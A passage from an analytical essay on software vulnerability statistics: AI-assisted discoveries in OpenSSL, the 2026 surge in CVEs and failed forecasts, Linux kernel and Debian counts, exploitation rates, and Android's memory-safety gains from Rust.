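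Most of the flaws were minor. OpenSSL rated 12 of June's 18 as Low, the lowest of its four severity levels, including one that an attacker could trigger only with at least about half a gigabyte of input. June's High-rated flaw allowed a malformed signed message to make a program use memory it had already released, which might let an attacker run code. A researcher at the security firm Calif.io found it in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic.

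That flaw also affects version 1.0.2, so it had been in released code for at least 11 years. Some of January's flaws date back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. The search after Heartbleed, two audits and years of fuzzing had all missed them. The old code therefore still contained flaws during the quiet years after 2016. Those years were probably quiet because people had already found most of what their methods could find.

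The later AI finds were mostly in newer code. OpenSSL says that 20 of the 27 vulnerabilities in the advisories of 9 June and 25 August do not affect version 1.1.1, released in 2018. (For one of the 20, it says older versions have a related weakness that it cannot fix without breaking other programs.) Several are in OpenSSL's support for QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. So the better practices introduced after Heartbleed did not keep new code free of vulnerabilities. They may still have lowered the density of vulnerabilities in new code, but nobody can calculate that without knowing how much code of each age the searchers covered.

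Ten of those 27 vulnerabilities were each reported by at least two separate parties, as Schneier would have expected. Four people reported one of them, a flaw that let attackers forge encrypted messages, between 12 March and 28 May, and OpenSSL published the fix on 9 June. An attacker could also have found it during those three months. The overlap may partly reflect people using similar AI models, so it does not show that few flaws remain.

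### Comparison with the surge of 2014

OpenSSL and a rival library, WolfSSL, each fixed roughly a dozen flaws in September (Kovacs, *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, 2026). Four more OpenSSL flaws followed in November, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日*, 2026). These bring OpenSSL's total for 2026 to more than 60, over twice the yearly average from 2014 to 2016.

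As in 2014, the main cause was almost certainly better searching. The old flaws were already there, and WolfSSL had a dozen in one month, compared with 36 CVEs in the eleven years to 2020. Forecasts extrapolated from OpenSSL's reports in the four years before Heartbleed, or from 2017 to 2019, would have missed the surges that followed, because the counts in those quiet periods gave no sign of them.

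The surge in reports after Heartbleed followed a single shock that brought people and money to one neglected project. The later surge comes from AI companies' searches, which they can repeat on any project whenever they have a better model. Attackers can do the same with the models available to them. Reports fell back within three years of Heartbleed, but whether they fall again depends partly on whether AI search exhausts the supply of flaws. Firefox offers better evidence on that question.

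It also depends on how well developers keep up with repairs. AISLE wrote the fixes for half of its 20 findings up to April, which helps a small team. But one of November's four flaws came from an incomplete fix in September, and Blessing and colleagues note that an OpenSSL patch in 2016 introduced a new vulnerability. September's release also fixed a High-rated flaw that could leak a program's memory unencrypted, much as Heartbleed did twelve years earlier. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) mentions no reports of attacks using it.

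## The world's count of CVEs and the forecast for 2026

The yearly total of CVEs combines counts from thousands of projects like OpenSSL, each with its own reporting habits and its own people searching for flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November, about twice the total for 2025. The yearly total can't be converted to a defect density, because nobody knows how many lines of code the world's software contains. It also depends on whether people who learn of a flaw choose to publish it.

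### From a flaw to an entry

A CVE usually starts when someone finds a vulnerability and tells the vendor. The vendor writes a fix, a CNA (often the vendor itself) assigns an identifier and publishes the entry, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details.

People who find vulnerabilities gain credit, and sometimes money, from publication. AISLE keeps a tally of the flaws it has found in OpenSSL, and many companies pay bounties for reports. In *M-STAR*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018) cite over 20,000 new vulnerabilities found through the bounty platform HackerOne in 2016. That is almost twice the number they counted over 16 years in Debian, a free version of Linux that comes with tens of thousands of programs. Many bounty reports never become CVEs, because they concern a company's own website and nobody else has to install a fix. People who want to use a flaw in an attack,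 or sell it to someone who does, benefit only from keeping it secret.

Vendors have more mixed motives for disclosing vulnerabilities. Customers are more likely to install an update if they know it fixes a security flaw, but a quiet fix doesn't alarm them or add to the product's record of known flaws. The unreported repairs OpenBSD's developers made before release 2.2 were quiet fixes.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes it riskier for vendors to keep quiet about flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to give a first warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The warning goes to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so it does not create a CVE, and the duty covers only flaws known to be exploited. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about the vulnerabilities they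 have fixed. This could raise the public count much more than the warnings do, even if the software has no more flaws than before.

Some CNAs cover large numbers of small products made by other people. Patchstack sells protection for WordPress websites and publishes CVEs for plugins, the small add-ons that give a site a contact form or a photo gallery. Each entry also advertises the company's service. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 3,219 entries from Patchstack in the first four months of 2025 and 1,828 in the same months of 2026. On 5 March 2026, Patchstack published 268 of the 490 entries worldwide. Its lower count in 2026 took almost 1,400 entries off the world total, but this is poor evidence that plugins became safer, since the company may have processed fewer reports.

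### A new rule for the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel long avoided distinguishing security fixes from other bug fixes, and outsiders, such as companies that sell versions of Linux, requested most of the kernel's CVEs. In February 2024 the developers became the CNA for their own code and began assigning CVEs much more broadly. According to the kernel's documentation, almost any bug in the kernel might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when someone fixes it. The developers therefore describe themselves as "overly cautious" and assign a CVE to any bug fix that might matter for security. They assign CVEs only once a fix is available, so fixing more bugs produces more CVEs.

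The yearly count rose from roughly 300 in 2023 to more than 3,000 in 2024, though the kernel did not become ten times less secure. Growth under the new rule has since been modest. Gamblin counted 804 entries in the first four months of 2025 and 1,022 in the same months of 2026. By comparison, Alexopoulos and colleagues found only 1,303 kernel vulnerabilities in Debian's records for all 16 years from 2001 to 2016, although those records leave out minor flaws, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

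The rule is defensible because kernel developers cannot know which systems a given bug affects or what security policies the owners of those systems have. But anyone who treats the kernel's CVE count as a measure of its security will mistake the new rule for a sudden decline in security. If a future team assigned CVEs only to proven vulnerabilities, the count could fall and security could appear to improve when only the rule had changed.

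### The database falls behind

NIST fell behind with its work on the US database in early 2024 and never caught up. In 2025 its staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes the result as "record output, falling coverage". In April 2026 NIST began giving priority to flaws in critical software and flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It moved every unprocessed entry published before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to process other entries, but Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) cautioned that nobody knew how quickly NIST would respond.

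NIST used to give every entry its own severity score, even if the CNA had already supplied one. It no longer does this routinely, so more scores now come from CNAs, including vendors rating flaws in their own products. If average severity falls after April 2026, the change in who assigns the scores may be part of the reason.

### Debian's old releases

Reports of flaws in OpenBSD's 1998 code became less frequent over the years. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Debian, whose security team publishes an advisory when it fixes an important flaw in the current stable release. A stable release is a set of program versions that Debian keeps mostly unchanged for years, apart from fixes.

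A study of Debian found 10,747 vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2016, with a clear upward trend. Debian's growth, from 8,500 packages in its 2002 release to 52,000 in its 2017 release, doesn't fully explain the rise, because the average number of vulnerabilities per affected package also rose. The kernel, two browsers and a few other large programs accounted for much of the total.

New code was another possible explanation, so Alexopoulos and colleagues compared old and new versions of two popular programs. For PHP, the programming language behind most websites, reports about version 5 had settled at about four a quarter, then rose to about ten after version 7, the next major version, appeared. Of the 93 vulnerabilities that affected version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017, 78 also affected version 5. The researchers suggest that the launch attracted people looking for flaws in the new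 code, who found old ones instead. For OpenJDK, which runs Java programs, 31 of 38 vulnerabilities reported in the second half of 2017 were also in a version that had entered Debian in 2008.

Finally, they followed one whole release, Debian 7, from May 2013 to November 2017, and found that vulnerability reports per quarter increased slightly. They concluded that the supply of vulnerabilities showed no sign of running out, and that people who searched harder were still finding more.

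The result for Debian 7 is weaker than the PHP comparison. For a year in the middle, the study could not fully separate flaws in Debian 7 from flaws that affected only Debian 8, so those counts are upper limits. Some of the flaws reported against Debian 7 were also probably in code added after its release. Debian usually repairs the old version of a program in a stable release, but it replaces browsers with newer versions, and Chromium and Firefox had 450 of the 2,339 vulnerabilities from 2015 and 2016.

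The study also did not measure discovery effort, which was certainly growing. It shows that vulnerability reports did not decline in Debian, a large collection of ordinary software, but the number of vulnerabilities left there may still have fallen.

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested whether past counts could predict future ones. They trained a small neural network on each package's monthly vulnerability counts and used it to predict the first nine months of 2017. For the ten packages with the most vulnerabilities, its predictions totalled 253, but the actual number was 390. It predicted 35 for the kernel, which had 70. Across 136 packages, its typical error was only about a fifth smaller than the error from simply averaging past months.

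### FIRST's forecast

CVE counts might be easier to forecast when added up across many programs, since surprises in one program could offset those in another. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association with members from more than 800 organisations, forecasts the world's total number of CVEs each year to help security teams plan their work.

FIRST's forecasting record was good until 2026. FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 CVEs for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. The actual count was 48,185, according to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026), so the prediction was about 6% too low. FIRST reports an error of 7.48%, presumably because it used a slightly higher count.

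On 11 February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The forecast came from a new statistical model that uses past CVE records and publication trends and allows for a structural change in 2017 and 2018. FIRST lists no inputs for the amount of code that exists or the effort people put into searching it for vulnerabilities. A much simpler method gives a figure close to the median. The total grew by 18% from 2024 to 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would produce about 57,000.

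The interval is more interesting than the median. Its lower end is the median divided by 1.98 and its upper end is the median multiplied by 1.98, so the model apparently treats errors as ratios. If the logarithm of the total follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is:

σ = ln(1.98) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.415

On that reading, a total of 100,000 is about 1.25 standard deviations above the median (ln(100,000 ÷ 59,427) ÷ 0.415), and FIRST gave roughly a 10% chance to a total above 100,000.

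The longer outlook is harder to understand because FIRST describes its medians of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028 as "continued growth", although both are below its median for 2026.

### The revision in May

In early May, Jerry Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, found that CVEs were running 46% ahead of the forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeated the figure in July. The 46% depends on a baseline of 43,757 CVEs for the year. Gamblin calls this baseline FIRST's February forecast, but it is far below the median that FIRST announced. It is even below the total for 2025, so any growth would have exceeded it. Spreading FIRST's median over the year in the same monthly proportions gives about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April. The actual number was 20,293, only 8% more.

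Gamblin then produced a new forecast of 65,632, often rounded to 66,000, using exponential smoothing, which projects a series forward from its past values and gives the most weight to the latest ones. The forecast for May to December averages 5,668 CVEs a month, almost exactly April's actual figure of 5,660, so it was in effect a forecast that the monthly count would stop growing. Gamblin warned that the model depended on the existing pattern of publication continuing, but expected any surprise to come from GitHub and VulnCheck publishing less, which would have lowered the total.

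The count passed 66,000 in mid-September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). DefectDojo sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it took its numbers directly from the US database. The database recorded 15,074 new CVEs in September, against a revised forecast of 5,736, and another 13,932 in October by the 25th.

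A later projection also soon proved wrong. In late September, Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that experts expected 96,000 CVEs by the end of the year.

| Forecast for 2026 | Published | Total | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST's median | February | 59,427 | Around the end of August |
| Gamblin's revision | May | 65,632 | Mid-September |
| Projection reported by Greig | September | 96,000 | By mid-November |

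The year's total was 88,770 CVEs on 25 October, and October had averaged 557 new ones a day. At that pace the year would end with about 126,000, above the upper end of the interval in FIRST's February forecast. The total could still fall within that interval if the pace slows a little, but the interval runs from half the median to double it, which is too wide to help a security team decide how many people to hire.

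Gamblin had four extra months of data in May, and forecasters had about nine by September, but each time a forecast of the year's total was still too low. Extrapolation worked in 2025 because the number of searchers and the rules for reporting changed gradually. A 7% error in such a year is a poor guide to how large the error will be when one of them changes suddenly.

### Which count doubled?

The best-known figures for the surge come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which examines disclosures from January to August. Greig gives its totals as 5,045 for January and 10,740 for August, an increase of 113%.

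Other sources give different counts for the same months. Gamblin counts only 4,283 for January, while DefectDojo's figures imply about 12,700 for August. The sources may be using different publication dates or inclusion rules. The increase within Google's series is probably reliable, because the same team counted both months. But combining Gamblin's January count with DefectDojo's August count would show disclosures nearly tripling, and part of that rise would come from switching sources.

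### How much of the rise comes from AI?

Until April, the rise came mostly from changes in reporting. Gamblin found that GitHub had published 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, and that this increase accounted for more than half of the world's growth. GitHub maintains its own list of advisories for open-source software, and it was assigning CVEs to old advisories that had never had one. These flaws were already public, but they count towards 2026 because their entries appeared that year. VulnCheck, a security company that issues CVEs for flaws no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 entries to 837. Gamblin wrote that this was "not a vulnerability explosion" and put the share found by AI at under 1%.

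Most of the additional entries were probably of little use to attackers. Gamblin estimated that only 0.6% of the CVEs GitHub would publish in the rest of the year would need immediate attention. In this estimate, a CVE needs immediate attention if it is on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities or has an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%.

GitHub's old advisories cannot easily explain the increase after that. September 2026 had 10,537 more CVEs than September 2025. GitHub had added about 880 extra entries a month in the spring. These would have had to increase twelvefold to account for the difference, but Gamblin had expected them to level off as GitHub finished the old advisories.

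The timing suggests that AI contributed to the rise. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model to find and fix flaws in their software. According to DefectDojo, models of similar ability went on sale in June. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high or critical vulnerabilities that month, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. A clean-up of GitHub's old advisories would not produce such a jump. The increase over the old record was still only about 900 CVEs in a month, a small part of the world's total.

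Google's figures on risk also suggest that people were finding new and serious flaws. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google counted 131 high-risk disclosures in January and 350 in August. Their share of all disclosures rose from 2.6% to 3.3%, whereas adding many minor old entries would have lowered it. Google attributes part of the increase to more vendors being affected and to vendors publishing many flaws at once. Trend Micro, however, says that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. Both findings may be right, since Google assigns its own risk ratings and the companies may be comparing different periods.

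Vulnerabilities directly credited to AI account for much less. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined two lists of vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, for a total of 1,061. Its other figures imply about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of the year, of which 1,061 is about 3%. The true share must be higher, because finders need not mention their tools, but nobody knows by how much.

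AI discovery is probably the main cause of the rise since June, and new reporting practices were the main cause before May. The two causes overlap, because AI makes it easier both to find new bugs and to write up old ones and request CVEs for them. Developers are also using AI to write more code, which may be adding new vulnerabilities. To separate these causes, researchers could take a random sample of September's CVEs and trace each flaw to the release that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. They could also ask the finders what tools they used.

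None of the explanations implies that existing software suddenly got worse. The surge and the slower growth of earlier years are therefore equally poor evidence for or against Buterin's claim that bug rates fall over time.

### Exploited vulnerabilities

Two counts of exploited vulnerabilities for 2026 differ widely because they measure different things, so counting only exploited vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily avoid these problems.

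| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to August 2026 | January to June 2026 |
| What it counts | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | Flaws of any age newly listed as exploited |
| Number exploited | 141 | 495 |
| Change in exploitation | Up 67% a month compared with 2025 | Up 10% on the previous six months |

Google's 141 compares with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6, although a summary line on Woollacott's article puts the increase at "almost 100%". The real increase may be larger than 67%, because attackers had only a few weeks to use flaws disclosed in August, but most of a year to use those disclosed in early 2025.

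Zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month to 11. If Google's monthly totals include zero-days, the number of exploited flaws that were already public nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to compare software before and after a patch and work out what the patch repaired. If they're right, publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw, as Rescorla feared two decades earlier.

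Greig describes a case in which an AI agent from a firm called Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which companies use for remote access. The first group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. The defenders' AI had found the flaw first, but that did not help customers who were slow to install the fix.

VulnCheck's figures are more reassuring. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% in six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. About 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with VulnCheck's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. In Google's data, by contrast, exploitation grew almost as fast as disclosure. According to Zero Day Clock, the world's CVEs averaged about 7,200 a month from January to August, 80% above the 2025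 average.

Google's and VulnCheck's figures may differ partly because disclosures were highest in July and August, after VulnCheck's period had ended. Google's sample is also small, so a few dozen cases greatly change its growth rate.

VulnCheck reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have become faster, but a surge in new CVEs could also lower the median. If the catalogue contains many more recent entries, the exploited ones will tend to be more recent too, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each flaw.

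### The 1% figure

VulnCheck's most widely repeated finding is that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities whose discovery was attributed to AI, or 1.3%. VulnCheck gives the overall rate as 1.4%. Poireault (2026) concluded in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers exploit flaws found with AI at the same rate as other flaws.

These two percentages are not comparable. The 1.3% is the share of a particular list of flaws that have ever been exploited. The 1.4% is the 495 newly exploited flaws divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, but many of the 495 were much older. For 148 of them, the first known exploitation came more than a year after publication.

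VulnCheck's breakdown by age allows a fairer comparison. It lists 191 flaws exploited before publication or within 31 days of it, and another 156 exploited later but within a year. So roughly 191 to 347 flaws were both published and exploited in the first half of 2026, or 0.5% to 1.0% of the CVEs published in that time. The AI-found flaws, which are mostly recent, were exploited at a slightly higher rate.

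Even so, 14 cases are too few to establish a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the AI-found rate is about 0.7% to 2.2%. A higher rate would also be unsurprising, because people tend to use AI to search for flaws in software that attackers care about. The exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list include some in Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's software.

Rules for issuing CVEs can also affect these counts. Zero Day Clock says that the growth in CNAs has increased the number of published CVEs but not the number listed as exploited, so it does not divide one by the other. VulnCheck's data cast doubt on the claim about exploited flaws. The number of exploited CVEs rose from 2024, and VulnCheck links the rise to Patchstack and two similar companies issuing many more CVEs for WordPress plugins. Patchstack was also the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws. A list of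 exploited CVEs cannot include a plugin flaw that has no CVE, even if attackers use it, so a new CNA can add to both counts.

Many AI findings have not reached the CVE catalogue. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, or about one for every 180. Some findings will turn out to be false or trivial, and others are waiting for a fix. VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for not updating its public record of the findings, even though more than 150 had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. VulnCheck took the small number of exploited flaws as a sign that the danger had been "overhyped".

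That judgement seems premature for flaws published only months earlier. Of the 495 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, 92 had been public for more than two years, and 55 of those 92 had been public for more than four.

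## Android's move to Rust and comparisons between languages

The world's CVE total covers all kinds of flaws in all kinds of software, so it can change for many reasons. Android, Google's phone operating system, allows a narrower test. Around 2019 its developers began writing more of their new code in languages that rule out one class of fault, and Google has published figures on that class since. Android is the strongest case for a real decline in vulnerabilities with a known cause, although Google's figures suggest that other factors also contributed.

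### Faults in the handling of memory

A program keeps its data in numbered places in the computer's memory. In C and C++, programmers have to make sure themselves that the program uses the right places. Suppose a program reserves eight bytes for a user's name, and the ninth byte records whether the user is an administrator. If the program copies in a nine-letter name without checking its length, the last letter overwrites the ninth byte, and an attacker who picks the right letter becomes an administrator. Heartbleed was a similar mistake in OpenSSL, which read past the end of the data instead of writing past it.

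Another common mistake is to use memory after releasing it. A messaging app might delete a message and reuse the space for a password. If another part of the app still holds the message's old address, it may display the password as though it were the message.

Rust is designed for the same low-level work as C++ but prevents both mistakes. It records the length of each block of data and stops the program if an access would fall outside the block. Its compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data and rejects any program in which an address could be used after the data it refers to is gone. Java gets a similar result by keeping data in memory for as long as anything refers to it.

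Stopping the program is safer than letting it overwrite adjacent memory, but the program still crashes. An attacker who could trigger the crash at will might shut down a service, as with the OpenBSD bug. Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which permits some operations that the compiler cannot check.

### Fewer memory faults, more of other kinds

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that the annual number of memory faults in Android's security bulletins fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projects 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September, and reports that they made up 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20% but gives no count. The last two columns of the table come from dividing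 each count by its share.

| Year | Memory faults | Share of all vulnerabilities | Implied total | Implied other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 236 | 151 |
| 2024 (projected) | 36 | 24% | 150 | 114 |
| 2025 | – | under 20% | – | – |

The falling share of memory-safety faults exaggerates the improvement up to 2022, because other faults seem to have doubled in the same period. Google describes the total number of faults over those years as fairly steady, at around 20 a month. By 2024 the total had fallen to about half its 2019 level, but Android still had more faults of other kinds than in 2019. The figures therefore show a steep decline in memory-safety faults, but no sign that Android's programmers were making fewer mistakes of every kind.

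Google argues that the remaining faults are less dangerous than memory faults. In 2022, memory faults made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. Over the preceding few years, they made up 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A memory fault may let an attacker run any code with the program's full privileges. A faulty permission check usually exposes one kind of information, and only to an app already on the phone.

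Memory faults rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually large number of vulnerability reports that year.

### Why new code matters more than old code

Android's developers left most of the old C and C++ in place, and in 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages. Google explains the decline by arguing that vulnerabilities decay as code ages. Like the Goel-Okumoto model, the argument assumes that people find a fixed fraction of the remaining faults in each period, so the share remaining after t years is:

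share remaining = e^(−t/L)

Here L is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. Google uses 2.5 years for Android and its Chromium browser, so five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google's other estimate, 3.4 times fewer, comes from a 2022 study of free software led by Alexopoulos and implies an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

A simple example shows how this lowers the total. Suppose that new code adds 100 memory faults a year, and that people find and fix a third of all existing faults each year, which is close to Google's 2.5-year lifetime. If 200 old faults remain at the start of a year, the new code brings the total to 300, and fixing 100 brings it back to 200. The table shows how many faults people find each year if developers change what they write.

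| Year | Unsafe code as before | New unsafe code halves every year | All new code is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 83 | 67 |
| 2 | 100 | 64 | 44 |
| 3 | 100 | 47 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 23 | 13 |

In the middle column, developers keep adding unsafe code for all five years, so the total grows, yet discoveries fall by 77%. Google's more detailed simulation, in which the code doubles every six years and the switch to safe languages takes ten, also produced a large fall despite growth in the unsafe code. This is why Google sees diminishing returns in rewriting old code. A team that replaces 10,000 lines of five-year-old C++ removes far fewer vulnerabilities than it would prevent by writing its next 10,000 lines in Rust.

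The word "decay" is slightly misleading, because old code gets safer only when someone finds and fixes its faults. If nobody looks for them, their average lifetime has no limit.

Google's formula fits OpenBSD's baseline vulnerabilities better with an average lifetime of 4.1 years than with 2.5. The longer lifetime predicts 61 reports in the first half of the study and 25 in the second, close to the actual 58 and 28, while the shorter one predicts 70 and 16. But the formula implies that very few faults remain in very old code. Even with the longer lifetime, a vulnerability would have about a 1 in 700 chance of lasting 27 years, as the flaw behind OpenBSD's crash did, and searchers using AI have also found flaws from 1998 in OpenSSL. Musa's curve has a long tail that allows for such cases, so Google's formula probably underestimates how many remain.

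### A decline faster than the model allows

Google's model also limits how fast the count can fall. If Android's developers had stopped writing memory-unsafe code in 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024, assuming an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. The projected figure was 36, almost as low, although the developers were far from stopping. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe. Even then, only about 21% of the new native code (code in C, C++ or Rust) was in Rust.

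If Google's estimate of how long vulnerabilities last is right, the move to Rust cannot explain the whole decline. The count for 2019 may have been unusually high. Google was also improving its defences for the old code in those years. It added Scudo, a memory allocator that makes many faults harder to exploit, put tools for detecting memory faults on phones, and did more fuzzing. Google acknowledges that the results were better than its simulation predicted and suggests this work as a possible reason.

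Google had already argued that such tools could not be the main cause, because other projects had adopted them without any major change in the kinds of vulnerability they had. The comparison is sensible, but Google does not name the projects or say how thoroughly they used the tools. GitHub's finding that new open-source code was no less likely to introduce a vulnerability in 2020 than in 2016 also makes it less likely that Android simply shared in a general improvement.

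The new languages were probably still the main reason memory faults became a small share of Android's vulnerabilities. The published figures omit the amount of new C and C++ written each year, so nobody can use them to calculate the new languages' exact contribution.

### The thousandfold difference

In 2022 Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, in which nobody had found a memory vulnerability. By November 2025 it had about 5 million lines, and Google had found one, a bug in the image-reading library CrabbyAVIF that could write past the end of a block of memory. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have prevented attackers from exploiting it anyway. Vander Stoep still counts it, which gives Rust a density of 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. He puts the density for Android's C and C++ at close to 1,000 per million lines,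 which is about 5,000 times as high, though he describes the difference only as more than a thousandfold.

The Rust figure is based on only one event, so chance could have affected it a great deal. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the density could be as high as 1.1 per MLOC. Even at that density, the C and C++ figure would be about 900 times as high.

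The figure for C and C++ is a bigger problem. Vander Stoep attributes it to historical data but does not show how he calculated it. In 2022 Google gave a density above 1 per KLOC (1,000 per MLOC), but only for "many" components, such as those that handle media, Bluetooth and short-range payments. These components process untrusted data, so they are likely to have some of the highest densities.

A density of 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines looks too high as an average for all of Android's C and C++. Android probably has more than 5 million lines in these languages, since they still made up most of its code in 2024. At that density, the code would have produced more than 5,000 memory vulnerabilities, or 22 years of discoveries at the 2019 rate, but the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. The historical data may include minor faults and faults that Google fixed before release,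 which would not necessarily appear in a bulletin. If it doesn't, the figure probably describes the riskiest components.

C code can also have a much lower vulnerability density than this. OpenBSD had 6.6 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines of code, although much of its code never handles untrusted input and its developers are unusually careful.

The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its vulnerabilities. By Google's formula, people find a third of a program's vulnerabilities in the first year and 55% in the first two. If the average line of Rust had been in use for only a year, the true density would be about three times the reported one. The gap between the true and reported densities could be wider if the people who search Android for vulnerabilities know C++ better than Rust.

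The Rust and C++ figures also cover different components. Android's Rust code includes a store for encryption keys, the software for a short-range radio, and part of the system for running virtual machines. Google points out that these are sensitive, but the high C++ figure comes from media and Bluetooth code. The Rust line count includes outside libraries that these components use, and an attacker may be unable to reach much of that code.

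Forecasters should not treat "a thousand times" as a measurement, because the difference depends heavily on the assumptions. If the average for C and C++ is 100 per MLOC, the Rust density is at the top of its confidence interval, and two thirds of the Rust faults have not yet been found, the difference shrinks from 5,000-fold to 30-fold. That would still be an enormous improvement by the standards of software engineering.

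### Unsafe blocks and better programmers

About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If these lines had memory vulnerabilities at the rate Vander Stoep gives for C and C++, they would contain about 200, but Google has found only the one in CrabbyAVIF. Vander Stoep suggests this is because an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on, programmers usually keep it small enough to reason about separately, and reviewers pay more attention to it. The radio software, for example, had just two unsafe operations in 2022, and the extra attention they received helped Google notice a possible timing fault and guard against it.

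Rust's good record could also come from better programmers or bigger budgets. Vander Stoep partly addresses this objection by comparing Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

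The withdrawal figures are some evidence that Rust also prevents faults unrelated to memory, because developers withdraw a change when it causes any serious problem. However, these controls apply to the comparisons of reviews and withdrawals, not to the thousandfold difference in density. They also don't account for the age of the program being changed. A new Rust component may be easier to change safely than a fifteen-year-old C++ component, regardless of the languages' merits.

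Rust does not ensure that a program does what its owner wants. If a programmer forgets to make an app ask for permission before reading a user's contacts, the app has the same vulnerability in Rust as in C++. Google hoped to prevent some common logic errors with Rust's type system, which lets programmers state rules about data that the compiler enforces. It has not published figures showing a comparable decline in these errors.

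### Seventeen languages on GitHub

If languages matter this much, projects written in different languages might have very different numbers of bugs. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) looked for such differences in 729 open-source projects in 17 languages, with 80 million lines of code and 1.58 million recorded changes. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix", which gave them 566,000 fixes. They used a regression to compare the number of fixes across languages, adjusting for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of changes.

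This measure differs from defect density because it depends on how many bugs a team repairs. If two programs are equally faulty, a team that repairs every bug has more fixes than a team that ignores them.

Six languages, including C and C++, had significantly more bug-fixing changes than average, and five, including Haskell, had fewer. The effects were small. If a project in an average language had four bug-fixing changes, the same project would have about five in C++ and about three in Haskell.

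Ray and colleagues also report that language explained less than 1% of the variation between projects. This figure understates the effect, because 96% of the variation came from the number of changes, and a project with more changes will naturally have more fixes. Language explained about a sixth of the variation left after all the adjustments.

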